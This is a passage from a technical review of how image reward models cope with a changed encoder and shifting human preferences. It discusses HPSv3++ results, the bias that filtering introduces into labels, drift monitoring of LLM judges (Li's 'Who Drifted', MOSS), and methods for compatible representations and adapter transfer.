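Even a clear result doesn't show whether the new encoder is unsuitable or has outdated training labels. To find out, the developer can retrain both models on new labels for the training comparisons. If the new encoder then does better on the new test labels, the old training labels were the problem.

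*HPSv3++* reports results from a similar test. Its table compares the original HPSv3 with a version adapted to the newer backbone, before any training on the new comparisons.

| Backbone | Old test set | New test set, appearance | New test set, following the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 76.9% | 74.5% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | 77.6% | 67.2% | 67.4% |

The newer backbone gains 0.7 points on the old test set but loses 7.3 and 5.9 points on the new ones, which gives interactions of −8.0 and −6.6. However, the new test sets have different images and questions, so these figures don't isolate the effect of a change in preferences.

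The original HPSv3 also helped to select the new labels. The developers discarded a comparison when both HPSv3 and a second model disagreed with the annotators, which removed about 29% of the comparisons on appearance and 34% of those on following the prompt. If they discarded test comparisons at the same rate, HPSv3 agreed with annotators on only about 53% of appearance comparisons and 48% of prompt-following comparisons before filtering. The filter therefore favours the original model and could account for much of the interaction. It could also remove sincere labels that show how preferences have changed.

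### Methods that address part of the problem

Four searches of the preprint server arXiv found no method for reward models that handles a changed encoder and changed preferences together. The searches didn't extend to the wider web, so such a method may exist. Work on monitoring and on compatibility between model versions covers parts of the problem.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, considers a product with a language model, called the judge, that scores its responses in place of people. If the average score falls, either the product has become worse or the judge has changed. To tell which, Li has the current judge rescore a fixed set of human-rated responses at regular intervals. Changes in the product can't affect these stored responses, so a shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings is evidence that the judge has changed. Li measures this evidence with a statistic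 that a developer can check after every score without raising the overall risk of a false alarm. An ordinary significance test, repeated after every score, gave false alarms in 75% of simulated runs where nothing had changed.

With 200 stored responses, the method detected a switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 runs on assistant answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. When the judge received a stricter prompt, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on assistant answers. In half of these runs the product also declined, but the method is designed to report only the judge's change in such cases.

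The method also relies on the human ratings staying valid. If people's standards change and a developer updates the judge accordingly, the judge's outputs will no longer match the stored ratings, and the method will report a change in the judge. Li suggests refreshing the ratings periodically. The test with two encoders needs the same step, since it has people judge old comparisons again.

*MOSS* (2026), a system for monitoring search and recommendations, records the date and the judge's identity with every set of scores. It treats an unannounced change of judge and a gradual change in user behaviour as separate risks. But if a provider replaces the model and keeps its name, the recorded identity stays the same, so a developer would still need fixed test items to detect the change.

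Research on compatible representations tries to make a new encoder work with components built for the old one. *Backward-Compatible Aligned Representations via an Orthogonal Transformation Layer* (2024) notes that keeping the new features close to the old ones can prevent the new encoder from learning all it could from new data. *λ-Orthogonality Regularization for Compatible Representation Learning* (2025) also learns a transformation in the other direction, from old features to new ones. Neither paper concerns reward models, and a compatible encoder would only help an old head keep predicting the labellers' old preferences.

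Chen and colleagues transfer predictions instead of features. On a phone, an adapter, a small set of added weights, can learn a user's habits, such as how they tag films, but it may not work after an update to the base model. Even when the new model had the same architecture, copying the old adapter lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and changed 23% of the answers that had been right. *Heirloom* runs the user's stored inputs through the old model and trains a new adapter to match the old model's predicted probabilities. On film tags, this kept accuracy at its earlier level and came within 1.7 points of retraining on the user's own labels.

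A developer could transfer a reward model in the same way, by training the new one to match the old one's predicted preferences. This wouldn't require the original labels, and it would work even if the two encoders had different numbers of features. But if the old model predicts that labellers will choose option A 73% of the time, and they now choose it only 27% of the time, the new model would learn the outdated 73%.

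*MUSCLE* (2024) also uses an adapter to reduce the errors that a new base model introduces. Such work often counts negative flips, which are answers that were right before an update and wrong after it. When preferences have changed, this count depends on when the labels were collected. If labellers used to prefer A to B but now prefer B, a model that switches its ranking from A to B makes an error according to the old labels and a correction according to the new ones.

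*HPSv3++* learns from new labels while protecting old preferences. At each training step, it computes one gradient from new comparisons and another from old ones. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the new gradient that opposes the old one. This keeps the model from forgetting preferences that are still valid, but can also stop the model from learning preferences that have changed. With a fixed encoder and a linear head, a label for A over B and a label for B over A produce gradients in exactly opposite directions. If the old comparisons all favour A and the new ones all favour B, the method therefore removes the entire new gradient.
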